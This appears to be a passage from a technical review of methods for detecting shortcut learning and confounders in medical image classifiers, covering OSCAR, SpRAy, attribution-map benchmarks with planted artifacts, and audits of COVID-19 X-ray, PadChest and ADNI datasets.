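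Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models trained with deliberately biased data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the models predicted blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in the training set were women. In CheXpert, nearly all the patients with effusion were women. In brain scans from ADNI, an Alzheimer's research project, nearly all the patients with Alzheimer's disease were men. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for CelebA, 0.76 to 0.92 for CheXpert and 0.89 for ADNI. As the training data became more balanced, the partial correlation fell toward zero for CheXpert and became negative for CelebA.

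A probe would have missed most of this difference in some models. For one network on CheXpert, a probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the most biased model's embeddings and 0.91 from the balanced model's. When the researchers removed the direction the probe used, the predictions hardly changed. A measure based on a single direction, such as sensitivity along a CAV, could therefore have missed the reliance on sex.

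OSCAR also maps how much each region contributes to the partial correlation. For CelebA, the largest contributions came from the lower face, and for CheXpert they were spread across the image. To test whether the networks relied on these regions, the researchers weakened activations there and strengthened them in regions that the task and reference models shared. On CelebA, this raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%, while the same procedure with shuffled maps left it at about 21% on average. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. So the maps located something the models used in the face photographs, but there is little evidence that they did so in the X-rays.

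The partial correlation measures how similarly two models rank image regions, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that sex accounts for 90% of the prediction or show how many diagnoses would change if the cue disappeared. It could also miss a shortcut in the same place as the disease, such as the color of a mole, because the task and reference models would then highlight the same region. The regions have to line up across images, which is easier for X-rays than for photographs of moles. The reference model may also use some of the shortcut, because balancing the training data makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't guarantee that the model won't learn it.

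### Keeping a map for each image

OSCAR's median can hide a shortcut that the model uses in only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends OSCAR to address this by calculating two partial correlations per image and keeping each image's results separate. Shortcut alignment is the agreement between the task and attribute models after accounting for the reference model. Task alignment is the agreement between the task and reference models after accounting for the attribute model.

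Each score has a map of the regions that support it. The method places an image's two maps side by side and uses non-negative matrix factorization to describe them as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups. An auditor can then look at the images that most strongly express each pattern. On CheXpert, the shortcut patterns often highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the task patterns highlighted the lungs.

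The researchers tested a vision transformer and ResNet50 on five datasets, each with a planted correlation. They estimated each group's error rate from half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half. If the ranking were useless, the top 20% of images would contain about 20% of the errors. The table shows the actual percentage, first for the vision transformer and then for ResNet50.

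| Dataset and attribute | Shortcut groups | Low task alignment | High shortcut alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: gender | 63.5 / 59.3 | 64.8 / 63.5 | 36.5 / 35.0 |
| CheXpert: sex | 57.1 / 40.2 | 60.8 / 43.0 | 27.8 / 25.1 |
| Waterbirds: background | 48.1 / 73.8 | 46.2 / 79.5 | 29.8 / 36.7 |
| Camelyon17: medical center | 43.4 / 46.2 | 55.3 / 53.6 | 17.1 / 19.7 |
| ISIC 2019: image source | 40.2 / 31.5 | 44.2 / 34.5 | 20.7 / 18.8 |

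Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and Camelyon17 contains lymph-node tissue from several medical centers. The groups concentrated errors in all ten cases, but ranking images by low task alignment alone found more errors in nine of them. The groups are therefore more useful for seeing what kinds of patterns occur than for finding errors.

Shortcut alignment alone was no better than chance on Camelyon17 and about the same on ISIC 2019. Task alignment may have done so much better because each map explains the class its own model predicted. When the task model is wrong and the reference model is right, their maps explain different classes and may differ for that reason alone. If so, an auditor might find many of the same errors by comparing the two models' predictions.

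To test whether the highlighted regions affect predictions, Achara and colleagues first masked them. Masking each group's shortcut regions narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of patients by 6 to 7 percentage points on CheXpert, but widened it by 8 to 10 points on Camelyon17. Missingness bias makes these results hard to interpret. With a finer grid on Camelyon17, masking random regions lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 24 points, while masking the task regions lowered it by only 6.

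They then left the image intact and rescaled the network's activations at each location while it made a prediction:

h′ = (1 − s)(1 + t) · h

Here s and t, both between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the location belongs to the shortcut and task maps after removing their overlap. The intervention switches off a pure shortcut location and doubles a pure task location. With group maps, it narrowed the vision transformer's gap on CheXpert, initially 36.9 points, by 12.8 points, but narrowed ResNet50's by only 0.1. It narrowed the gap by 3 to 4 points on Camelyon17, and by 7.4 and 1.0 points on ISIC 2019. Recalculating the maps and repeating the intervention up to five times narrowed the vision transformer's gap on CheXpert by 20.3 points, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

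Weakening only the shortcut locations is a clearer test of reliance, since strengthening the task locations could help for other reasons. It narrowed the vision transformer's gap on CheXpert by 13.8 points but had little effect on Camelyon17 or ISIC 2019, possibly because the medical center or image source shows in colors and textures across the whole image rather than in particular locations.

Both OSCAR and its extension need a sensitive-attribute label for every image used to train the two extra models, because the labels are used to train the attribute model and to balance the reference model's data. Neither method needs masks, but both measure reliance on a confounder the auditor already suspects, so they are not annotation-free audits in the sense used here. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery to find possible confounders first, then testing them one at a time.

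### Explaining 44% of a model's performance

Another way to measure reliance is to calculate how much of a model's performance depends on a set of identified signals. Researchers did this for vision transformers that predict a patient's sex from skin images taken through a dermatoscope. The models had an AUC of about 0.78 on images from hospitals not used in training, although a person can rarely tell the patient's sex from such images.

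The researchers compared clusters of images that the model mostly classified as male with clusters it mostly classified as female, and found that hair and stickers were more common in the male clusters. They also generated pairs of similar images that the model classified as different sexes, and looked for features that repeatedly differed. Their final list of visual signals was age, hair, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel. For each signal, they labeled 1,000 images by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest.

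To remove a signal's contribution, they reweighted the test images so that the signal no longer predicted sex. Each image received the weight

w = 1 / P(Y | A)

where P(Y | A) is the estimated probability of the patient's actual sex, Y, given the signals, A. Suppose 60 of 100 male images and 20 of 100 female images show hair. Among the images with hair, 75% are male, so each male image gets a weight of 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 and each female image a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. The totals are then 80 for each sex. The images without hair also balance, at 120 for each sex, so hair no longer helps to predict sex.

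The share of performance explained is the fall in AUC divided by the largest possible fall, down to guessing:

share = (AUC − AUC_balanced) / (AUC − 0.5)

All the signals together explained about 44%, equivalent to a fall in AUC from 0.78 to about 0.66. Hair alone explained about 37%. Hair isn't necessarily a spurious cue for sex, since men tend to have more body hair, but redness and rulers have no such obvious biological explanation.

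The remaining 56% could come from signals that nobody identified, or from identified signals that the classifiers labeled inaccurately. The 44% may also include signals that aren't on the list. If hairy skin also tends to be thicker, balancing hair partly balances thickness, and both effects are counted under hair. The result also depends on the test images. Stickers explained almost nothing, but only two test images had one, so the model could still have learned to use them.

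The 44% describes how a model predicts sex, so it doesn't measure how much a melanoma model relies on sex. The researchers tested that separately by training melanoma models on data in which melanoma was linked to sex, then reversing the link in the test data. When women had half the odds of melanoma that men had in the training data and double in the test data, AUC was 6% lower than with no link. Among the real sources of the images, the odds for women ranged from about 0.48 to 1.19 times those for men, so the direction of the link differs between clinics.

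## Do these methods find confounders that researchers planted?

Nobody has a complete list of the confounders in a clinical dataset, so an auditor who finds one, such as a ruler in the images, can't tell what else the audit missed. A heatmap may also highlight a ruler that the model doesn't depend on. To count misses and false alarms, researchers plant confounders by adding a mark to some images, or by selecting images so that an existing feature correlates with the label. They then compare the audit's findings with what they planted.

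*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a typical design for chest X-rays and skin images. The planted feature is either random noise across the whole image or a small square in a fixed or varying place. It correlates with the diagnosis in the training images but is equally common with both diagnoses in the test images, so a model that relies on it does worse on the test.

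Counting false alarms also requires clean models, which perform the same task without relying on the planted feature. Suppose an audit flags a hospital tag in 9 of 10 models that rely on it. This result is good if the audit flags the tag in only 1 of 10 clean models, but useless if it also flags the tag in 9 of 10 clean models.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran an influential early test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognize ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

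They checked that each model really depended on the planted signal by calculating a spurious score:

score = P(f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for image x, and j is the class with the planted signal. For example, if a model assigns 1,000 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag switches 900 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all three signals were below 0.1. They therefore didn't test models that relied on a signal more weakly, which may be more common in practice.

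The researchers examined three families of explanation: attribution maps from four gradient-based methods; TCAV, which measures sensitivity along a concept activation vector (CAV); and training-point ranking, which estimates which training images most influenced a prediction. If a tagged X-ray's most influential training images also have tags, the model may be relying on the tags.

The researchers scored the attribution maps with a standard measure of how similar two images look. Identical images score 1, and the researchers treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

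| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that the maps highlighted the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. The third row concerns false alarms. When the image had a tag, normal models' maps were moderately similar to spurious models' maps, though they should look different because the normal models didn't rely on the tag. The normal models' maps also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal tag map. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, came closest to the ideal map for both spurious and normal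 models.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms. It had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores didn't distinguish spurious models from normal ones. A related method uses image segments as concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

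Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, the median rating for the spurious models was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested (attribution maps, training-point ranking and TCAV). With a warning, it fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with the other two. So the explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only those who had a warning and used TCAV tended to reject the spurious models.

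These results are strong evidence against inspecting a few explanations and hoping to notice a problem. They are weaker evidence about auditing a whole dataset, because the second row of the table covers an auditor who sees only images without the signal, and a dataset audit would also include the images with it. The researchers didn't test SpRAy or any other method that groups explanations.

The second row is also hard to interpret. For three of the four methods, the similarity for the tag was below 0.4, so by the researchers' scale the maps from spurious and normal models looked quite different. But two normal models might also produce different maps because their training started from different random numbers. Without a comparison between normal models, we can't tell whether the tag caused the difference.

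### Can a classifier see what people miss?

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply published the same year, criticized these measures for lacking a clear baseline. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for detecting a known signal, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human observer with a classifier that uses an explanation to predict whether the explained model relies on a planted artifact. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, with 50% equivalent to guessing. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

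The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from two collections, and the artifact was a small square, a stripe or noise. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second collection, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images without an artifact from classes where the researchers had never planted one. These heatmaps showed no sign of the artifact that would be obvious to a person.

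This shows that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people can't see. But it only partly answers the objection, because the classifier had learned from 140 models already sorted by whether they relied on the same artifact. An auditor who could supply such examples would already know about the confounder. A better test of discovery would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares or stripes, then test it on models that rely on noise. Even if that worked, the classifier would only detect that something was wrong, and the auditor would still have to identify the confounder.

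### Six methods on chest X-rays

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) tested a wider range of methods on a medical task. The researchers trained models to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays, after adding an artifact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and none of the negative ones. The artifact was a hospital tag in a corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test images had the same proportion of artifacts as the training images. AUC rose with that proportion, reaching nearly 1 at 100%, so the most biased models would have scored best in ordinary testing.

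The main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artifact's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. If a tag covers 1,000 pixels and 700 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.7. A random ranking would score about 0.1. The researchers also measured whether the explanation changed in cases where adding the artifact changed the prediction.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP estimates how much each region of the image contributes by hiding different combinations of regions and observing the output. Attri-Net is a diagnostic model that first creates a map for each disease and then makes its prediction from the maps, so its explanation is part of the calculation. SHAP was excellent at highlighting the tag but had difficulty with the bright lines. The researchers attribute this to the way SHAP divides the image into regions, because a small tag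 is likely to fit inside one. In the examples they inspected, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way that was easy to interpret.

Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the artifact, which fits the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. However, Sun and colleagues' study included only images for which adding the artifact changed the prediction. This selection makes sense for the biased models, but if an artifact changes the prediction of a model trained without it, highlighting the artifact isn't clearly a false alarm.

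The study also measured only whether a map highlighted pixels that the researchers already knew were affected. It didn't test whether a radiologist looking at the map would notice the artifact or recognize it as a problem. The results can help an auditor choose a method to confirm a suspicion, but they don't show that either SHAP or Attri-Net would lead the auditor to an unexpected confounder.

### False alarms from conspicuous marks

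More recently, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on three sets of images, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The first set had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so the mark helped to tell them apart. The second had it on half of each, so the mark didn't help. The third had no watermarks, so the mark would be new to the model.

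The models trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same correlation, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The models trained on the second set had an AUC of about 0.89 on both test sets.

In all three groups of models, the watermarked area received about twice as much importance per pixel as the image average, and about the average amount when the watermark was absent. Five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, gave this result. If attribution maps showed what a model had learned, the watermark should have received much more importance in the first group, but it received the most in models trained without watermarks. Across all the models, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been useful or useless in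 training explained only 2% to 3%.

The researchers then reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the models performed about as well. But for two of the methods, including one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. These methods were therefore responding largely to the size of the pixel values.

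They found similar results with brightness across the whole image. Models were trained to tell animals from vehicles on images where the animals were darker and the vehicles brighter. Their AUC was 0.97 on test images with the same pattern and 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the class. Yet the importance assigned to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, and hardly on how the model had been trained.

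This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut. It could also affect SpRAy, which might group watermarked images together even if the model doesn't use the watermark. Such a group could still help with a dataset audit, because the auditor could then count how often the watermark occurs with each diagnosis. But the group alone wouldn't show that the model relies on the watermark.

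There are reasons not to dismiss attribution maps altogether. Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which don't distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence against it, and a model that relies on the watermark might differ from a clean one mainly in the sign of its attributions. Attribution maps also don't always assign relevance to conspicuous marks, as with the source tag on the horse photographs, which the deep neural network ignored.

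### SpRAy's groups against the truth

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify which images in a dataset contain a confounder. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on each of five datasets. For all but the last dataset in the table, they selected 1,000 images in groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490, the same proportions as in the invented ruler dataset. They trained on eight images from each group of ten and put the other two in the validation set, which they used to choose the final model.

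| Dataset | What the model predicts | Confounder | Validation accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 1.8% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | 94.0% | 7.3% |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 38.2% |
| Camelyon17 | Cancerous or healthy tissue | Color cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 9.2% |
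| Follicles | Early or growing ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 89.3% | 48.1% |

The low worst-group accuracy shows that most of these models relied heavily on the confounder. Follicles is the only dataset whose correlation the researchers neither created nor strengthened. Large follicles are usually growing, but the correct criterion is the arrangement of the surrounding cells.

Delzer and Bender also made a second version of each of the first four datasets. In these versions, the confounder splits one class evenly and the other into 490 images and 10, so only one group is small.

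The researchers ran SpRAy and used its groups to label every image. The next table shows how many images SpRAy assigned to each small group and how many of those belonged there. I converted the reported percentages to image counts.

| Dataset | True size of small groups | Images assigned by SpRAy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, one small group | 10 | 9 | 9 |
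| Smiling, two small groups | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling, one small group | 10 | no usable labels | – |
| Blond, both versions | 10 each | no usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, two small groups | 10 and 10 | no usable labels and 11 | 8 in the second |
| Camelyon17, one small group | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

The labels were nearly perfect for background brightness. Among images of people who weren't smiling, only 6 of the 30 (20%) that SpRAy assigned to the group with a bold watermark belonged there. For gender, the researchers couldn't obtain usable labels.

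Whether 20% is too low depends on what the group is used for. A correction method that treats the 30 images as one group would be wrong about 24 of them. But SpRAy's group contained six of the ten exceptions, while an auditor who picked 30 of the 500 images at random would expect to find fewer than one. Someone who looked through SpRAy's 30 images would have a reasonable chance of noticing what was unusual about some of them.

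Part of the error also comes from how the researchers defined the groups. Every Smiling image has a watermark, and they counted it as bold if its opacity was above 0.5. Two watermarks with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 look almost the same but have different labels. Many follicles were similarly close to the boundary between small and large.

### How much the person contributed

These labels mostly came from a person who outlined clusters by hand on a two-dimensional plot of the spectral embedding. Delzer and Bender also tried four automatic clustering algorithms, including k-means, but almost never got usable labels from them. Only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points, occasionally gave acceptable results. The researchers suggest that the algorithms failed because the groups differed so much in size.

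The plots could also be misleading. The researchers drew them with two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP. UMAP usually separated the groups more sharply, but it also tended to break the large group into several pieces. Someone who didn't know how many groups to expect could mistake the pieces for separate strategies. The researchers found that comparing several plots was most reliable.

The choice of layer mattered most. For background brightness, a middle layer of the network gave clearer groups than a late one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. Success also seemed to depend on whether the heatmaps were consistent within a group and different between groups, rather than on how readable they were. Clear heatmaps often led to poor groups on the face photographs, while heatmaps that looked worse often led to good groups on Squares.

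Delzer and Bender knew what the confounder was when they adjusted these settings, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce some of their results. The table is therefore closer to a best case for SpRAy on these datasets than to what a blind audit would achieve. However, the datasets were deliberately difficult. A larger collection with the same proportions would have more images in its small groups, which might make those groups easier to recognize.

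SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature that nobody had planned. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the selected images the bar appeared only with healthy tissue. These images stood out more than those with an unusual color cast. In CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped people by background color instead of gender, perhaps because background color happened to correlate with hair color in the small sample.

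Such groups counted as failures because they didn't match the planned confounder, though the black bar would be a useful discovery in a real audit. The researchers had no labels for these features, so they couldn't measure how accurately SpRAy grouped them or whether the models relied on them. Still, the result shows that a conspicuous but minor artifact can draw attention away from a more important one.

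### A difference that nobody can see

A watermark or a square is easy to plant but may not resemble the differences between real scanners. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients at one hospital. The task is to decide whether a single slice contains a tumor. The scans come with more than 100 recorded attributes, and the researchers created spurious correlations by selecting images based on these attributes, without altering them.

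For example, they took all the slices with tumors from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and all the slices without tumors from 3-tesla scanners. Two types of network reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same correlation, but only 52% and 55% on test images without it. Models trained on randomly chosen patients had a test accuracy of 77% to 82%. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results.

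Other attributes had much less effect. When the researchers linked tumors to ethnicity, menopause or type of surgery in the same way, test accuracy stayed between 69% and 77%. So even a perfect correlation doesn't always produce a strong shortcut, probably because these attributes are harder to detect in the images.

Won and colleagues report that people can't tell 1.5-tesla from 3-tesla images by eye. This makes field strength a hard test for explanation methods, because a method could group the 1.5-tesla images perfectly and an auditor still might not see what they share. Scanner records would reveal the connection if the auditor had them. Won and colleagues didn't test any explanation methods, so it's not known whether SpRAy or the others would pass this test.

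The benchmark's second strong confounder is vertical orientation. When images with tumors faced up and the others faced down, models reached 100% validation accuracy but 52% test accuracy. The difference in orientation comes from flipping images during data preparation, not from the scanners, and would be obvious to anyone who compared the two classes.

### Local or diffuse, discrete or continuous, common or rare

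Small, visible marks are the easiest confounders to confirm with a heatmap. The attribution methods did much better with the hospital tag than with the blur, and SHAP did better with a tag than with long bright lines. SpRAy can also find large confounders. Background brightness, which covers most of the image, produced the best groups in Delzer and Bender's study, probably because it was simple and the network represented it clearly in a middle layer. Gender in face photographs was much harder to find, since it involves many features, such as hairstyle, makeup and the shape of the chin.

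Subtle differences between scanners may be harder still to find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that clustering a model's embeddings is poorly suited to finding them, because training encourages a network to ignore variation that doesn't matter for the task. This is a good reason to expect clustering to miss differences in image quality that cause errors. It applies less to shortcuts, because a model that uses field strength to predict tumors has to represent field strength somewhere. An auditor who already suspects a diffuse confounder can instead use generated counterfactuals like those of Xing and colleagues.

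The source tag on the horse photographs formed clear groups, while the watermark of varying opacity did not. One reason may be that a confounder that is either present or absent should be easier to group than one that varies continuously. But the two experiments also differed in model, task and group size. Continuous variation can't be the whole explanation, because SpRAy handled background brightness well, and that varies continuously too.

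These studies also can't show how large a group of images has to be for a method to find it, because none of them varied group size and confounder type separately. SpRAy found groups of ten when the confounder was simple, but it made many mistakes on Follicles, where the small groups had more than 100 images.

As in the ruler dataset, a very common confounder doesn't stand out within one diagnosis. In the field-strength dataset, every training image with a tumor comes from a 1.5-tesla scanner, so SpRAy couldn't divide the tumor images by field strength. Analyzing images with and without tumors together would restore the variation in field strength, but the groups might then just match the diagnoses.

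## What have audits found in real clinical datasets?

When researchers have not added a confounder themselves, the value of a finding depends largely on how they followed it up. In audits of COVID-19 models, for example, researchers then tested several explanations for what they saw.

### COVID-19 X-rays from different sources

Early in the pandemic, few chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients were publicly available, so several teams combined a new collection of COVID-19 images with an older collection from patients without the disease. Any difference between the collections, such as the style of the printed markers, correlated perfectly with the diagnosis.

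DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained COVID-19 detection models to see what such models learn. Their 408 positive X-rays came from publication figures and websites, and their negative ones came from a single US hospital. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

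Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on new images from the same dataset and poorly on images from the other dataset. The Spanish images came from one region, which the researchers had expected to mean fewer spurious correlations, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from a wider range of hospitals and a different period.

The drop in performance could have had other causes, so the team tested alternative explanations. Simpler networks had the same drop. The disease might also have looked different in the two datasets, since published figures probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while a Spanish patient with a positive lab test could have normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

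Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers (labels for the left or right side of the body), arrows and the edges of the image. Image generators trained to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa, changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

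To confirm that the models used the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. These swaps had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, so the models probably used patient positioning too.

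This last result shows why testing at another hospital can mislead. Positioning differed between positive and negative patients in both datasets, so a model that used this difference would also score somewhat higher on the external test. Networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the X-ray view in both datasets. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the models' performance. This is plausible, since half of the performance didn't transfer and some of what did came from positioning, but they didn't measure how much of the transferred performance came from such cues.

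### Detecting differences in sharpness and contrast

The sharpness and contrast of an X-ray depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's software. An auditor can't crop these properties out as they could a marker, and signs of disease also appear as differences in contrast. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) therefore trained networks to recognize only sharpness and contrast.

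Researchers took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings, randomly split them in half, and altered the sharpness of one half. A network that learns to tell the halves apart can't be using signs of disease, so it must be using sharpness. They call such a network a shortcut detective, and they trained others in the same way to detect changes in contrast.

Each detective had to pass two tests on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system. In the first test, the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months, so the detectives should have been unable to separate them, and their AUCs were 0.47 to 0.56. In the second, the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, and the corresponding detectives separated the classes perfectly.

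They then applied the detectives to four other COVID-19 datasets. The table gives the AUC for separating positive from negative images. An AUC far from 0.5 in either direction indicates a difference between the two.

| Dataset | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (11 Spanish hospitals) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

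Zhang and colleagues conclude that COVIDx has both shortcuts and the other three datasets have neither. The contrast result for BIMCV differs significantly from 0.5, but so do some results for the Henry Ford images, which the researchers assumed were clean. The method therefore can't rule out weak differences.

A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on new COVIDx images, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A model trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. These results are consistent with the COVIDx model having learned shortcuts. But the researchers didn't retrain it on COVIDx images with equalized sharpness and contrast, so other differences could be responsible.

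DeGrave and colleagues also took their Spanish positives from the BIMCV project, but combined them with negatives from PadChest, an X-ray collection from a Valencia hospital. Zhang and colleagues took both classes from BIMCV. Images from the same project can therefore end up in a badly confounded dataset or a fairly clean one, depending on where the negatives come from.

### Diagnosing the lungs without the lungs

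Another way to audit a dataset is to remove the part of the image that a doctor needs and check whether a model can still make the diagnosis. This doesn't require guessing the confounder. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, using lung outlines drawn by software.

The strictest test blacked out a whole rectangle around the lungs, which also hid the lungs' shape. Models trained and tested on the rest of the image still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, the lowest of the five conditions tested. Because these models had trained on blacked-out images, missingness bias can't explain the result.

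A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The area outside the lungs therefore seems to contain more information than these three variables.

For all five conditions, models trained on full images also did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. This is harder to interpret because fluid collects around the lungs and the heart lies between them, so cutting along the outline of the lungs removes some genuine evidence. The models also were not trained on any masked images.

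The researchers asked a radiology resident to examine 75 images with different parts removed. In the images without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 instances of disease, and one of these was an enlarged heart that was still visible. So the rest of the image gave this doctor little evidence of disease. But only one person took part, and some diagnoses were difficult without knowing the X-ray view, even on full images.

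The audit didn't establish what the models used instead. SHAP maps highlighted a pacemaker in one full image, a known confounder for enlarged hearts. In images without lungs, they highlighted areas at the edge for no apparent reason.

Sourget and colleagues also studied glaucoma, using 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A model trained on full photographs had an AUC of 0.68, and one trained on only the disc had 0.78. Without the disc, the AUC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. This looks like the desired pattern, since the models did best with only the region doctors use.

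But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma images, the disc-only model's AUC rose to 1.0. This suggests that the model treated a larger visible area as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone isn't one. Masking may have created this shortcut, since a full photograph has no mask whose size a model could use. So the result doesn't show that the full-image model had the same problem.

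### A confounder from preprocessing

Before training a model on brain MRI scans, researchers often use software to delete everything outside the brain, a step called skull-stripping. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that this step affects what models learn. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, they used 990 ADNI scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from people without the disease, matched by age and sex.

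The researchers trained the same type of network on whole-head and skull-stripped scans. They also made black-and-white versions by turning every point brighter than a threshold white and the rest black, which removed the texture of the brain tissue. The table shows average accuracy on new ADNI scans and on scans from the researchers' local studies in Austria.

| Scans | ADNI | Local |
|---|---|---|
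| Whole head | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |

On ADNI, skull-stripping raised accuracy by about 10 points, and removing the texture afterwards made little difference. The attribution maps for skull-stripped scans were concentrated at the edge of the brain. These results suggest that the models relied mainly on the brain's size and shape.

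The researchers also ran SpRAy on the maps. The groups it found matched the division between patients and healthy people for only one of the eight models. That model was trained on whole-head scans converted to black and white with a high threshold, and one of its groups had unexpected relevance on the skull. For the model trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans, the false alarms formed two groups, one with relevance in the temporal lobes and the other around the fluid-filled ventricles. SpRAy helped to describe the models' strategies, but the evidence about skull-stripping came mostly from training the network with and without it.

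It is debatable whether this is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume as evidence of it. Tinauer and colleagues object that the models depend on an outline that software creates and make less use of other signs of the disease in the tissue.

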